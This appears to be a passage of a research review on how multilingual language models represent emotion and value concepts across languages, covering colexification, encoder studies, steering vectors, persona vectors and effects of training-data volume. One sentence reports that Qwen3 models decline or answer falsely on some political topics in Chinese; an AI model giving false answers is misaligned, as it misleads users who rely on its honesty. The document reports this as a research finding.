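Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, studied emotion words in 2,474 languages. They used word lists instead of running text and looked for *colexification*, where a language uses one word for two concepts. For example, the Persian word *ænduh* means both grief and regret, while *dard* in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, means both grief and anxiety.

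Researchers built a network of 24 emotion concepts for each of 20 language families, linking two concepts when the same word expresses both. An algorithm then sorted the concepts into clusters. The researchers compared the families' clusters on an index that is 1 for identical clusters and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average was only 0.09, against 0.35 for colour words. For example, anxiety is associated with fear in the Tai-Kadai languages, but with grief and regret in the Austroasiatic ones. The families' main similarity was that they separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions and calm from agitated ones.

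Language families spoken closer together had more similar clusters. Similarity correlated at −0.26 with geographic distance, so distance accounts for about 7% of the variation. The reported significance test treats the 190 pairs of families as independent, which overstates the certainty.

Jackson and colleagues attribute the geographic pattern to contact and common ancestry, but they did not measure culture itself. Contact seems more likely than common ancestry, because linguists cannot trace separate language families to a shared ancestor. The method may also miss some differences, because word lists show that a word has two senses but not how often people use each.

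### 81 languages in two multilingual encoders

Thompson and colleagues trained separate embeddings for each language, whereas a chat model handles all its languages in one network. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, came closer to that situation by comparing 81 languages inside two multilingual networks, mBERT and XLM-R-large. Both are *encoders*, which turn text into vectors but do not write replies. The words came from Swadesh lists, the lists of basic vocabulary that linguists use to compare languages, and 196 concepts had usable vectors in every language. For each of the 3,240 pairs of languages, the researchers followed these steps:

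1. Feed each word to the encoder on its own and average the final-layer vectors of its parts.
2. Subtract the average vector of all the words in that language, to remove what they have in common.
3. Compute the cosine distance between every two concepts within the language, such as "good" and "big".
4. Rank these distances, correlate the ranks with those in the other language, and subtract the correlation from 1.

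The result is 0 if the distances fall in the same order in both languages and 1 if the two orders are unrelated. Over all concepts, it averaged 0.91 in mBERT and 0.93 in XLM-R-large, so the average correlations were below 0.1. The match is still better than chance, because in each group of concepts tested, none of 2,000 random shuffles of the concept labels produced a match as good. Much of the mismatch is probably noise, because these encoders were trained on running text but here received single words.

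Wang and colleagues divided the concepts into four domains and estimated the effects of geographic and genealogical distance together:

$$d_{ij,k}=\alpha_k+\beta_{\text{geo},k}\,g_{ij}+\beta_{\text{gen},k}\,a_{ij}+\tfrac12(u_i+u_j)+e_{ij,k}$$

Here $d_{ij,k}$ is the dissimilarity of languages *i* and *j* in domain *k*, $g_{ij}$ is their geographic distance and $a_{ij}$ is their genealogical distance. The level $\alpha_k$ is the dissimilarity of a pair when both distances are average. Each slope $\beta$ is the change in dissimilarity when one distance rises by a standard deviation and the other stays fixed. The terms $u_i$ and $u_j$ allow for languages that are unusually different from all the others. In the table, the first number in each cell is for mBERT and the second is for XLM-R-large.

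| Domain | Level | Geographic slope | Genealogical slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological core (body, people, kinship) | 0.90, 0.93 | −0.0016, 0.0058 | 0.0222, 0.0211 |
| Nature and motion | 0.92, 0.98 | −0.0046, −0.0024 | 0.0220, 0.0179 |
| Socio-cultural | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.0114, 0.0081 | 0.0234, 0.0187 |
| Grammar and function words | 0.89, 0.97 | 0.0005, −0.0022 | 0.0257, 0.0160 |

Greater genealogical distance between languages is associated with greater dissimilarity in every domain and in both encoders. Geographic distance shows this association in both encoders only for socio-cultural concepts, where the 95% intervals for its slope are 0.0087 to 0.0141 in mBERT and 0.0055 to 0.0107 in XLM-R-large. The genealogical slope for these concepts is still about twice as large as the geographic one.

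The genealogical slope may partly reflect spelling. Related languages spell many words alike, and mBERT gives the same string of letters the same input vectors in any language, regardless of meaning. For socio-cultural concepts, the slope is already about 0.030 in these input vectors, before any layer has processed the word, compared with 0.026 at the final layer.

The measure of relatedness is rough. It compares the sounds of basic words rather than positions on a family tree, so borrowed words also make languages look related. In one of the study's examples, it puts Icelandic closer to Marathi, an Indo-Aryan language of India, than to Scots, which is Germanic like Icelandic. A similarity that comes from descent can then appear in the model as an effect of geography. This error probably doesn't explain the whole socio-cultural gradient, because it should affect the other domains too, and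 they show no consistent geographic slope.

The encoders' training data could also explain both slopes. Wang and colleagues did not include data volume in their regression. The terms $u_i$ and $u_j$ would absorb its effect if each language added its own noise, but not if the effect depended on the smaller of the two languages' volumes. They also had to drop Javanese because more than half of its words had vectors identical to those of other Javanese words.

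The two encoders often give different results for which languages differ most. Across the 3,240 language pairs, their dissimilarity scores for the same words correlate at 0.53 for socio-cultural words and at only 0.21 for words about nature and motion. At least part of what the study measures therefore reflects the encoder rather than the languages.

### Similar overall, but with a regional pattern

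Socio-cultural meanings are the most similar across languages, but they also vary most clearly with distance. Both can be true because the first finding is about the level $\alpha$ and the second is about the slope $\beta$. In mBERT, socio-cultural dissimilarity rises from 0.863 for two languages one standard deviation closer together than average to 0.886 for two that are one standard deviation further apart than average. Over the same range, dissimilarity for nature and motion falls from 0.929 to 0.920. Socio-cultural dissimilarity would exceed dissimilarity for nature and motion only at more than three standard deviations above the average distance.

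The level is probably low because many of the domain's 59 concepts are numerals, colours, sizes and opposites. In most languages, "four" is likely to be close to "five", and "big" to "small". Thompson and colleagues also found the highest alignment in tightly organised vocabulary of this kind. The remaining differences can still follow regional habits of speech, which neighbours pick up from each other.

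Wang and colleagues suggest that nature words differ more because people live in different environments. But neighbouring peoples usually share a landscape and a climate, so this explanation predicts that nature words diverge with distance. Instead, the slope for nature and motion is slightly negative in mBERT and indistinguishable from zero in XLM-R-large.

### Geography is not culture

A geographic gradient is hard to attribute to shared values. For example, *Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological Signals* (2020), an earlier study of mBERT, one of the same encoders, tried to separate descent, location and grammar in the model's distances between languages, but found descent and location mixed together in the clusters.

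Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, put climate, ancestry, culture and geography into one regression. They described each word by how close it is to words for 13 aspects of experience, including colour, smell, emotion and social life. They had all four measures for 29 languages. They also asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate words on the same 13 aspects. The standardised coefficients were:

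| Source of word meanings | Climate | Ancestry | Culture | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and web text | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Wikipedia and film subtitles | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.18 |
| Speakers' ratings | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.07 | −0.22 |

With climate in the model, geography never had a positive effect distinguishable from zero. The socio-cultural gradient in the 81-language study could therefore partly reflect climate, which Wang and colleagues did not control for. Culture had a significant effect on word embeddings only when the text included film subtitles. Dialogue may contain more information about how people treat each other than an encyclopedia does, although many subtitles are translations.

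The analysis may be somewhat biased towards climate, since seven of the 13 aspects concern the senses and bodily movement. But climate also predicted differences in the emotional and social aspects. The ratings are weaker evidence than the text because they cover only eight languages, which make 28 pairs.

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found more support for culture. They used Wikipedia in 35 languages and 38,500 English essays by native speakers of the same languages, written in response to prompts from a shared set of 28. Because all the essays were in English, they could be compared without matching words across languages. Essays by people with the same first language were still more similar than essays by people with different ones.

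Lewis and colleagues compared these differences with geographic, environmental, lexical, grammatical and cultural distance. Their cultural measure covered ten areas of life, including religion, law, and emotions and values. They concluded that both cultural and environmental distance predict differences in meaning. Together with the subtitle result, this suggests that text carries some cultural signal beyond climate and descent, but that the strength of the signal depends heavily on the kind of text.

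### From basic words to value concepts

The socio-cultural domain in the 81-language study includes "good", "bad" and "correct", but most of its words have little to do with values, such as "green", "wash", "rope" and "five". Its geographic gradient is therefore not evidence that the meaning of fairness or harm varies by region.

Abstract words may vary more than these basic ones. Lewis and colleagues sorted words into ten groups by how concrete people judged them to be, and found that meanings were more similar across languages in the more concrete groups. The correlation between concreteness and similarity was 0.82 for Wikipedia and 0.78 for the essays. Mistranslation of abstract words such as "injustice" could explain this pattern in Wikipedia, but not in the essays, which were written in English. Thompson and colleagues found no such relation, but they examined a tenth as many words and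 only each word's 100 nearest neighbours.

Lewis and colleagues also found that languages agree more about relations within a topic than about relations between topics. For example, words for family members may form a similar cluster in two languages, but that cluster may lie closer to words about injustice in one language than in the other. Value concepts apply to many topics, so cultural differences may show up more in relations between topics than in the short lists of basic words.

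The encoders are also a limited guide to current chat models. mBERT and XLM-R-large each have fewer than a billion parameters, and neither has been through post-training. A current chat model has far more capacity and training text, so it could represent regional differences that these encoders miss, but post-training could weaken those differences.

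## Directions for value concepts inside multilingual models

The 81-language study mostly used words like "rope" and "five". In 2024, Xu and colleagues examined value concepts themselves, in models that write replies, and their study is still the most direct test of relatedness against data volume. The models they used, LLaMA2-chat, Qwen-chat and BLOOMZ, are now old. They came out in 2022 and 2023, and the versions in the study have between 560 million and 70 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have repeated the full analysis on newer models, so the evidence behind the results deserves a close check.

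### From text pairs to vectors

The study covers seven concepts, each with an existing English dataset of contrasting texts. For each concept *c* and language, Xu and colleagues fed *N* pairs of texts to the model and computed

$$v_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_{i+}-r_{i-}\right)$$

Here $r_{i+}$ is the activation at the last position of the positive text in pair *i*, and $r_{i-}$ is the corresponding activation for the negative text. These models process text from left to right, so only the last position can reflect the whole text. Each layer has its own vector.

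To check that a vector captures its concept, they used it on pairs that had played no part in computing it. The vector recognises a pair if the positive text's activation lies further along it than the negative text's:

$$v_c\cdot \hat r_{i+}>v_c\cdot \hat r_{i-}$$

Accuracy is the share of test pairs for which this holds, and guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ. Chichewa, a language spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries, makes up 0.00007% of the model's training text.

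| Concept | Positive and negative example | Pairs used for the vector | English | Tamil | Chichewa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Exposing an employee's fake news; covering it up | 3,028 | 91.7% | 82.6% | 69.1% |
| Deontology (duties) | A bus driver should drive safely; should skip passengers when late | 1,592 | 91.5% | 84.4% | 73.4% |
| Utilitarianism (well-being) | Getting free milkshakes; buying a cream cheese shake | 18,254 | 76.9% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
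| Fairness | A mother does yardwork; she cooks | 3,383 | 75.9% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Truthfulness | Pittsburgh gets more rain than Seattle; it always rains in Seattle | 3,776 | 84.1% | 81.7% | 74.7% |
| Toxicity | An ordinary sentence; an obscene insult | 8,000 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 82.8% |

For the seventh concept, harmfulness, accuracy averaged 98.3% over all 16 languages. These are results for the best layer, which flatters them a little.

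The harmfulness test looks too easy. BLOOMZ's listed training languages don't include Finnish, yet its accuracy on the Finnish pairs was still 94%. One English pair contrasts a question about customer segments with a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. These texts differ in topic as well as in harm, so a vector that separates business from hacking would pass the test. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes checking for this kind of problem by training a classifier on the wording alone, without the model's activations. On short true and false statements, such a classifier did little better than chance, while truth vectors from LLaMA2 reached 96% and 99% in one transfer test. The classifier would probably score much higher on the harmfulness and toxicity pairs. Utilitarianism and fairness have lower accuracies, but their pairs are better matched.

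### Which languages have similar vectors

Xu and colleagues then computed the cross-lingual consistency of each language pair and averaged it over the seven concepts. They included only the 12 languages in each model's training text.

Vectors for different concepts still score well above zero on this scale. Within English, their average similarity was 0.56 in LLaMA2-chat-7B and 0.49 in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and BLOOMZ. Between English and French, the average was 0.92 to 0.95 for the same concept and 0.44 to 0.54 for different ones. A similarity of 0.5 between two languages is therefore about what two different concepts would give. Part of the similarity between different concepts may be real, because all seven contrasts set something good against something bad. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* by contrasting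 each kind of moral wrong with other kinds or with breaches of social convention. They applied this method to 14 newer models but did not compare languages.

The pattern across languages depended on the model:

- In LLaMA2-chat-7B, English stood apart, and the other languages were more similar to one another. "Apart" is relative here, since English and French still had a similarity of 0.95.
- In BLOOMZ-7B1, English was similar to the other languages with plenty of text. Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, the four with the least text, stood apart.
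- In Qwen-chat-7B, neither English nor Chinese, its two main languages, was notably similar to the rest.

This is good evidence that training data affects the geometry. The test texts, cultures and language families were the same for LLaMA2 and BLOOMZ, but English was an outlier only in LLaMA2, whose training text is 90% English. The models also differ in design and post-training, so training data may not fully explain the difference.

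Among BLOOMZ's four outliers, related languages had very similar vectors. Tamil and Telugu, both Dravidian, were close to each other, and so were Swahili and Chichewa, both Niger-Congo. Similar data volumes can't explain the match between Swahili and Chichewa, because BLOOMZ's training text contains about 200 times as much Swahili. But the languages in each pair are also spoken in the same region, southern India for the first pair and eastern Africa for the second, so geography or culture could also explain the matches.

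The result for Spanish fits none of the hypotheses. Spanish makes up 11% of BLOOMZ's text, and the sample includes three closely related languages, but its vectors were inconsistent with those of the other languages. Xu and colleagues left this for future work.

No simple way of combining two languages' data volumes fits both models. If languages with similar volumes had similar representations, that would explain why English stands apart in LLaMA2, where every other language has less than 0.2% of the text. It would not explain why Catalan in BLOOMZ, with 1.1%, is no closer to Tamil, with 0.5%, than to English, with 30%. If similarity were instead limited by the language with less data, that would explain BLOOMZ's outliers, but English in LLaMA2 would then match every other language at least as well as those languages match each other, and it doesn't. Perhaps a model forms separate representations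 for a dominant language and poor ones for a language with very little data.

Cosine similarity can't show whether a concept transfers better in one direction than the other, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether one language's vector works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if the borrowed vector recognised the concept at least as well as the target language's own vector. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, transfer succeeded in 55% of cases when the source language's accuracy was at least as high as the target's, and in 6% when it was lower. In BLOOMZ-7B1, the figures were 68% and 33%. Some of this asymmetry follows from the success criterion, because a less accurate target vector is easier to match. The gap between the models suggests that a more balanced mix of training languages makes concepts easier to share. The vectors also have a causal effect across languages, since adding English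 vectors to LLaMA2's activations changed its behaviour in other languages.

### Correlations with relatedness

Xu and colleagues took four measures of linguistic similarity from the lang2vec tool, covering descent (which they call genetic similarity), location, grammar and sound systems. They correlated each measure with cross-lingual consistency in two ways. The pooled correlation uses all 66 language pairs. For the grouped correlation, they split the pairs into two groups by data volume and averaged the two groups' correlations. Each cell gives the pooled correlation and then the grouped one.

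| Model | Genetic | Geographic | Syntactic | Phonological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat 7B | −0.04, 0.77 | −0.25, 0.21 | −0.12, 0.63 | −0.03, −0.06 |
| LLaMA2-chat 13B | −0.17, 0.53 | −0.17, 0.35 | −0.12, 0.65 | 0.09, 0.24 |
| LLaMA2-chat 70B | −0.07, 0.78 | −0.26, 0.30 | −0.12, 0.66 | 0.00, 0.01 |
| Qwen-chat 1.8B | 0.06, 0.42 | −0.03, 0.00 | 0.07, 0.32 | −0.02, 0.05 |
| Qwen-chat 7B | 0.03, 0.39 | −0.04, 0.04 | 0.07, 0.33 | −0.01, 0.17 |
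| Qwen-chat 14B | 0.01, 0.42 | −0.03, 0.14 | 0.01, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.14 |
| BLOOMZ 560M | 0.20, 0.43 | −0.03, 0.38 | 0.13, 0.55 | −0.12, −0.29 |
| BLOOMZ 1.7B | 0.23, 0.45 | −0.01, 0.43 | 0.21, 0.67 | −0.13, −0.28 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 0.16, 0.36 | −0.06, 0.31 | 0.09, 0.52 | −0.11, −0.26 |

When the languages are pooled, relatedness seems to explain almost none of the similarity between their vectors. Within the groups, languages with a common ancestor or similar grammar have clearly more similar vectors. Geographic closeness has a weaker effect, which almost disappears in Qwen. Xu and colleagues conclude that models learn the relations between languages, but that unequal amounts of training data distort them.

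The results for sound systems are a rough control. Written text contains little direct information about sound systems, so a strong positive correlation would have been suspicious, and there is none. The genetic and syntactic results are hard to separate, partly because lang2vec can fill gaps in its grammar data from related languages. Xu and colleagues did not compute partial correlations between the two.

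They also point out that Qi, Fernández and Bisazza found a similar pattern for factual knowledge in 2023. If a model's knowledge of facts is also more consistent between related languages, the cause is probably general, such as shared vocabulary and sentence structure, and has little to do with morality. A non-moral control concept such as temperature would have tested this.

### What the grouped averages rest on

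Xu and colleagues labelled English as high-resource in LLaMA2, English and Chinese in Qwen, and all but the four languages with the least training data in BLOOMZ. They put every pair with at least one high-resource language in one group and the remaining pairs in the other. The following numbers come from working out the pairs from these lists. Two languages are "related" if they belong to the same family.

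| Model | Pairs with a high-resource language | Of these, related | Pairs of two low-resource languages | Of these, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat | 11 | 4 | 55 | 7 |
| Qwen-chat | 21 | 4 | 45 | 7 |
| BLOOMZ | 60 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

The LLaMA2 result is the firmest. Pairs that include English are more often related (4 of 11) than other pairs (7 of 55), but they are less consistent, so pooling the two groups can hide a relation that exists within each. The correlations in the two groups average 0.77, and since no correlation can exceed 1, both must be at least 0.54.

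However, the correlation rests on few languages. Ten of the 11 related pairs come from English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan, and the eleventh is Finnish and Hungarian. The five Indo-European languages share an ancestor, an alphabet and many words, and four of them descend from Latin. So the correlation mostly measures whether the Romance languages resemble each other and English, which is a clear case of Galton's problem. Xu and colleagues report no permutation tests or confidence intervals. The three sizes of LLaMA2 are not three independent replications, because they share a developer and a training mix.

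In BLOOMZ, the grouping doesn't control for data volume, which was its purpose. The larger group contains 28 pairs of two high-resource languages and 32 pairs that combine a high-resource language with a low-resource one, such as English and Chichewa. All ten related pairs are among the 28, which are also more consistent than the other 32. Data volume alone could therefore produce a correlation with relatedness inside this group.

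BLOOMZ's smaller group has six pairs, from only four languages. The two related pairs, Tamil–Telugu and Swahili–Chichewa, were the very similar ones, so the correlation in this group was presumably high. But four languages can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a permutation test based only on which languages are related could never give a p-value below 1/3. These six pairs also have as much weight in the average as the other 60. If their correlation was 0.9, an average of 0.36 means that the other 60 pairs had a correlation of −0.18. The paper gives only the average, so BLOOMZ's evidence for relatedness may come entirely from the two related pairs in the smaller group.

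Qwen's results are the least informative. Its developers named only English and Chinese as training languages, and Xu and colleagues guessed ten more from how well the model recognised the value concepts in them. They therefore chose these ten by the quality of the same vectors they then compared. The amount of training text in each language is also unknown.

### The effect of translated texts

Xu and colleagues argue that errors from Google Translate hardly matter, because similar noise in every language would leave the overall patterns intact. But translation systems also learn from text, so translations into Chichewa are probably worse than translations into French. Poor translations would make the vectors noisier and less consistent for the same languages that stood apart in BLOOMZ. Independent errors would not make Tamil match Telugu, though, so this objection weakens the evidence for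 data volume more than that for relatedness.

They also argue that translated text tends to resemble its English source, which should have brought English closer to the other languages in LLaMA2. However, only the English text was original. The other eleven sets came from one translation system, so they could resemble each other more than any of them resembles the English. The BLOOMZ results are some evidence against this explanation, because English did not stand apart in that model, which received the same texts.

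Later work suggests that good translation preserves most moral content, at least in well-resourced languages. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish. Human annotators had already labelled the posts for concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Skórski trained classifiers to detect each concern in the originals and in the translations, and measured how often each classifier ranked a post with the concern above one without it. On the Reddit posts, the Polish scores were lower by 0.016 for authority, 0.010 for loyalty, 0.007 for care and 0.006 for fairness, with no detectable difference for sanctity.

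Skórski attributes the larger gap for authority to differences in how Poles express it. That seems unlikely, because the Polish posts were translated from English and kept their original labels. A simpler explanation is that the translation lost some of the meaning, or that the network that encoded the posts handles Polish less well than English.

*Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested twelve open models on TruthfulQA, the dataset from which Xu and colleagues took their truthfulness pairs. It used the English original and professional translations into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. The models did best in English and worst in Basque, but the gaps were smaller than the researchers had expected, and machine translation was a workable substitute for professional translation. Polish and Spanish are easy cases compared with Telugu or Chichewa, where the effects of translation quality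 and data volume are hardest to separate.

The vectors are a second source of noise. Xu and colleagues found that a small number of text pairs was enough to reach the best accuracy, but they checked this in English. Reblitz-Richardson uses a better test. It recomputes each direction from 200 random resamples of its text pairs and counts the direction as stable if the recomputed directions have an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original. Running this test in each language would show how much of Chichewa's inconsistency is noise.

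Xu and colleagues explicitly set cultural differences aside and tested no cultural distance, so even perfect translations would not make this a study of culture. Their sample would also make cultural distance hard to test. Catalan and Spanish share Spain's survey answers, and Tamil and Telugu share India's, so some of the most closely related languages are also the closest culturally. The correlation with genetic similarity could therefore partly reflect culture. Finnish and Hungarian are the most useful pair for separating language relatedness from culture, but Xu and colleagues do not discuss them. Averaging over seven concepts also hides whether particular cultures differ on fairness but not on truthfulness.

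### Studies of newer models

The nearest modern follow-up is *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026), which covers 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. Its vector represents the model's helpful assistant character rather than a value concept. To compute it, Yoo and colleagues asked the model 50 questions on subjects such as friendship, abortion and world peace, and averaged its activations as it answered. They then subtracted its average activations when it answered as one of 30 characters, including a soldier, a hacker and a shaman.

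Cosine similarity to the English vector ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, and it correlated at 0.77 with each language's share of Common Crawl. The correlation was 0.83 in Gemma 2 27B and 0.48 in Llama 3.3 70B, so the link with data volume holds in three model families but varies in strength.

Noise explains little of the low similarity, 0.38, between the English and Swahili vectors. When Yoo and colleagues repeated the procedure, the two English vectors had a similarity of 0.969 and the two Swahili ones 0.886. If the noise in the two languages is independent, identical underlying directions would have a measured similarity of about $\sqrt{0.969\times0.886}=0.93$. Correcting for noise by dividing 0.38 by 0.93 raises it only to 0.41. Repeating the procedure can't reveal translation errors, however, and here too the questions were machine translations from English that no native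 speakers had checked.

Yoo and colleagues also tested relatedness, using the difference between each language's basic vocabulary and that of English. When a regression included both this measure and the Common Crawl share, the share still predicted similarity (standardised coefficient 0.70), but vocabulary did not (p = 0.18). This seems to favour data volume over relatedness, but the test compares every language only with English, and only three of the other 30 (German, Dutch and Swedish) are Germanic. It could not detect a match between two other related languages, such as the one between Tamil and Telugu.

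Chinese doesn't fit the pattern. It has one of the largest shares of Common Crawl, and probably an even larger share of the training text, since Qwen3's developer is Chinese. Yet its similarity was only 0.62 to English and averaged 0.51 to the other non-English languages, which averaged 0.79 with one another. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona includes a rule-following component, because Qwen3 models decline or answer falsely on some political topics in Chinese. If so, the cause is closer to the developer's choices than to the values of the Chinese public, and a survey of those values would not predict it. Chinese in Qwen3 also resembles English in LLaMA2, in that each is the developer's main language and has a geometry distinct from that of the other languages.

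Other recently studied directions vary less across languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares vectors for positive versus negative sentiment in Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2. Each language's vector was nearly parallel to a joint multilingual vector. The similarity was at least 0.98 for Chinese in all three models and slightly lower for Javanese, which has little text, at 0.94 in Qwen-3 and 0.97 in Llama-3.2. Comparing with a joint vector probably understates the gaps between single languages. Yoo and colleagues cite two conflicting results on the refusal direction, which separates declining a request from complying. One team found nearly parallel vectors in 14 languages, and another found that the English refusal signal carried over only weakly to four African languages. Scarce data could also explain this conflict.

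A few studies look at values in the narrower sense, but they cover too few languages to test whether the geometry tracks culture, language relatedness or training data volume. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026, a different team from the 2024 study) started from Chinese rather than the usual English. They generated 14,400 Chinese dilemmas about 12 values, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law, with topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*. They translated these into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, and had language students check the results. Value vectors computed from the Chinese texts also shifted the model's choices towards these values in the other five languages, so the sharing across languages is not just an effect of starting from English. The study does not measure how similar the six languages' own vectors are.

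*Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) studies how values relate to each other instead of single directions. It identifies the units in Mistral that respond to each value, in English and in Chinese, and counts how many units two values share. The pattern was similar in both languages, with justice and the rule of law overlapping strongly, but the overlaps were larger in Chinese. The researchers suggest this is because Chinese has a richer and more flexible vocabulary. A likelier reason is that Mistral's training text is mostly English, so the model may separate the concepts less sharply in Chinese. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) measures how vectors for ten basic human values affect answers to questionnaires in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, but doesn't measure the vectors' geometry.

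As of December 2026, no published study seems to have compared one set of value vectors with cultural distance, language relatedness and data volume together. Small samples are one obstacle. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) finds less consistent answers in lower-resource languages, but warns that eight languages are too few to separate data volume from script, family, region and translation quality. The 31 languages that Yoo and colleagues used would give 465 pairs, including Tamil with Telugu and Hindi with Urdu. A practical way to make the comparison would be to compute fairness and truthfulness vectors for those languages, preferably from texts that native speakers wrote.

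## What the amount of training data does to language geometry

In BLOOMZ, the value vectors of Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa were separated from those of languages with more training text. Scarce data could cause such a gap even if speakers of every language had the same values. This could happen in at least four ways, and researchers have tested some of them by training models on data mixtures they controlled.

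### How scarce data changes a language's representations

The first is *tokenization*. Before a model processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually fill the vocabulary with the most frequent strings in a sample of text, so words from a language that is rare in the sample break into more pieces. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, counted tokens in translations of *The Little Prince*. LLaMA-2 uses 1.3 tokens per English word and 3.8 per Chinese word. Baichuan2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, uses 1.6 per Chinese word, so the Chinese script does not explain LLaMA-2's high count.

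When a tokenizer splits a word into fragments, the model has to put them back together before it can represent what the word means. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Their tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of all five languages but still split many Arabic words into small fragments, and the layers up to layer 3 mostly reassembled them. Arabic and English vectors from the same layer may therefore reflect different stages of processing.

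Second, a rare language causes fewer training updates. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, using pairs of artificial languages. Each sentence starts as a single symbol, which expands into two. These expand again, and the fourth round of expansion produces the words. The two languages share the rules for the early expansions, which stand for meaning, but have different rules and symbols for the later ones, which stand for wording. Networks learn such rules in reverse order, starting with the ones that produce the words. With little data, a network learns a language's wording but doesn't get as far as the rules the two languages share.

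Doshi and colleagues trained networks on a fixed amount of data from two artificial languages. As one language's share of the data fell, its representations became steadily less similar to the other's. Culture can't explain this, because the two languages were built to express the same content. Dissimilarity approximately followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.5, so a tenfold cut in data roughly triples it. For real languages, with online presence as the measure of data, the exponent was about 0.2, so a tenfold drop corresponds to an increase of about 60%. Similarity also fell when the two artificial languages shared fewer levels of rules, so data volume and relatedness both mattered in the same networks.

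In the theory, *similarity* means a shared pattern of neighbours and *alignment* means shared directions. Cosines between concept vectors measure alignment. In the artificial languages, alignment appeared only if some training sentences mixed the two languages, and halving the rate of mixing doubled the amount of data needed. A low-resource language probably appears in few mixed sentences, so its fairness vector could point in an unusual direction even if the model has learned the concept well.

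Real languages may need less help than artificial ones to develop shared representations. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compares four models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, whose training text contained between 0% and 5% translations. The share of translations had little or no effect on alignment, and even the model trained without any had partly shared representations. However, this experiment varied translations rather than mixed sentences, and real languages share names, numbers and loanwords, which the artificial ones did not.

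Third, the representations of two languages can align more closely when one dominates the training data. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained models on two copies of English with separate vocabularies, so that "dog" in one copy and "dog" in the other were unrelated symbols to the model. The input vectors of matching words had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 when each copy supplied half of the text, and 0.28 when one copy supplied 90%. The model also predicted the rarer copy about as well as a model trained on twice as much text from that copy alone.

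This result matters for the question of culture because two languages with identical grammar, meanings and values had almost unrelated input vectors. It also shows that unequal data can bring languages closer, contrary to what the results from artificial grammars suggest. However, Schäfer and colleagues did not find the same effect on alignment for English and French, so the effect may depend on the languages having identical structure.

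Harrasse and colleagues varied the share of English in the training data between 20% and 90% and extracted *features*, recurring patterns of activation that a second network identifies. As the share of English grew, the overlap between the features of other languages and those of English rose from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped more with one another, at 89%. Languages shared the middle layers in every mixture, and also in a model trained without any English, so sharing doesn't require a dominant language, though a dominant language does affect which features they share. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports an effect in the other direction, where adding a second language to the training data changes the relations among English concepts.

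The last of the four is uneven use of the available dimensions. *Isotropy* is how evenly a set of activations varies across all of a model's dimensions. One measure of it, IsoScore, is 1 if the variation is equal in every direction and close to 0 if nearly all of it lies along one line. If a model with *d* dimensions spreads a language's variation evenly over only *k* of them, the score is

$$\text{IsoScore}=\frac{k-1}{d-1}$$

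Using 1,024 of 4,096 dimensions would therefore give 0.25. Low isotropy can make a language's vectors for fairness and truthfulness look more alike than they should.

### Thirty languages in nine models

Meyer and Buys tested whether low-resource languages have less isotropic representations. They fed sentences in 30 languages to three models each from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 1 to 12 billion parameters. For every layer, they computed IsoScore and the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens from the same language. A high average means the language's tokens lie in a narrow cone. They then computed the rank correlation of each measure with the amount of text in each language. Each cell below gives the range over the three models in a family.

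| | Llama 3 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, middle layer | −0.93 to −0.89 | −0.91 to −0.85 | −0.75 to 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, final layer | −0.95 to −0.88 | −0.74 to −0.58 | −0.42 to −0.25 |
| IsoScore, middle layer | 0.06 to 0.20 | −0.17 to 0.26 | 0.53 to 0.83 |
| IsoScore, final layer | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.48 to 0.73 | 0.25 to 0.53 |

In the final layer, languages with less training text were more crowded and less isotropic in all nine models. This pattern was strongest in Llama and weakest in Gemma, which handles many languages best. The correlations for the largest Gemma model, −0.25 and 0.25, could be due to chance, because with 30 languages a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to pass the usual 5% threshold. In most middle layers of Llama and Qwen, average crowding also rose from each tier of languages to the next tier with less text.

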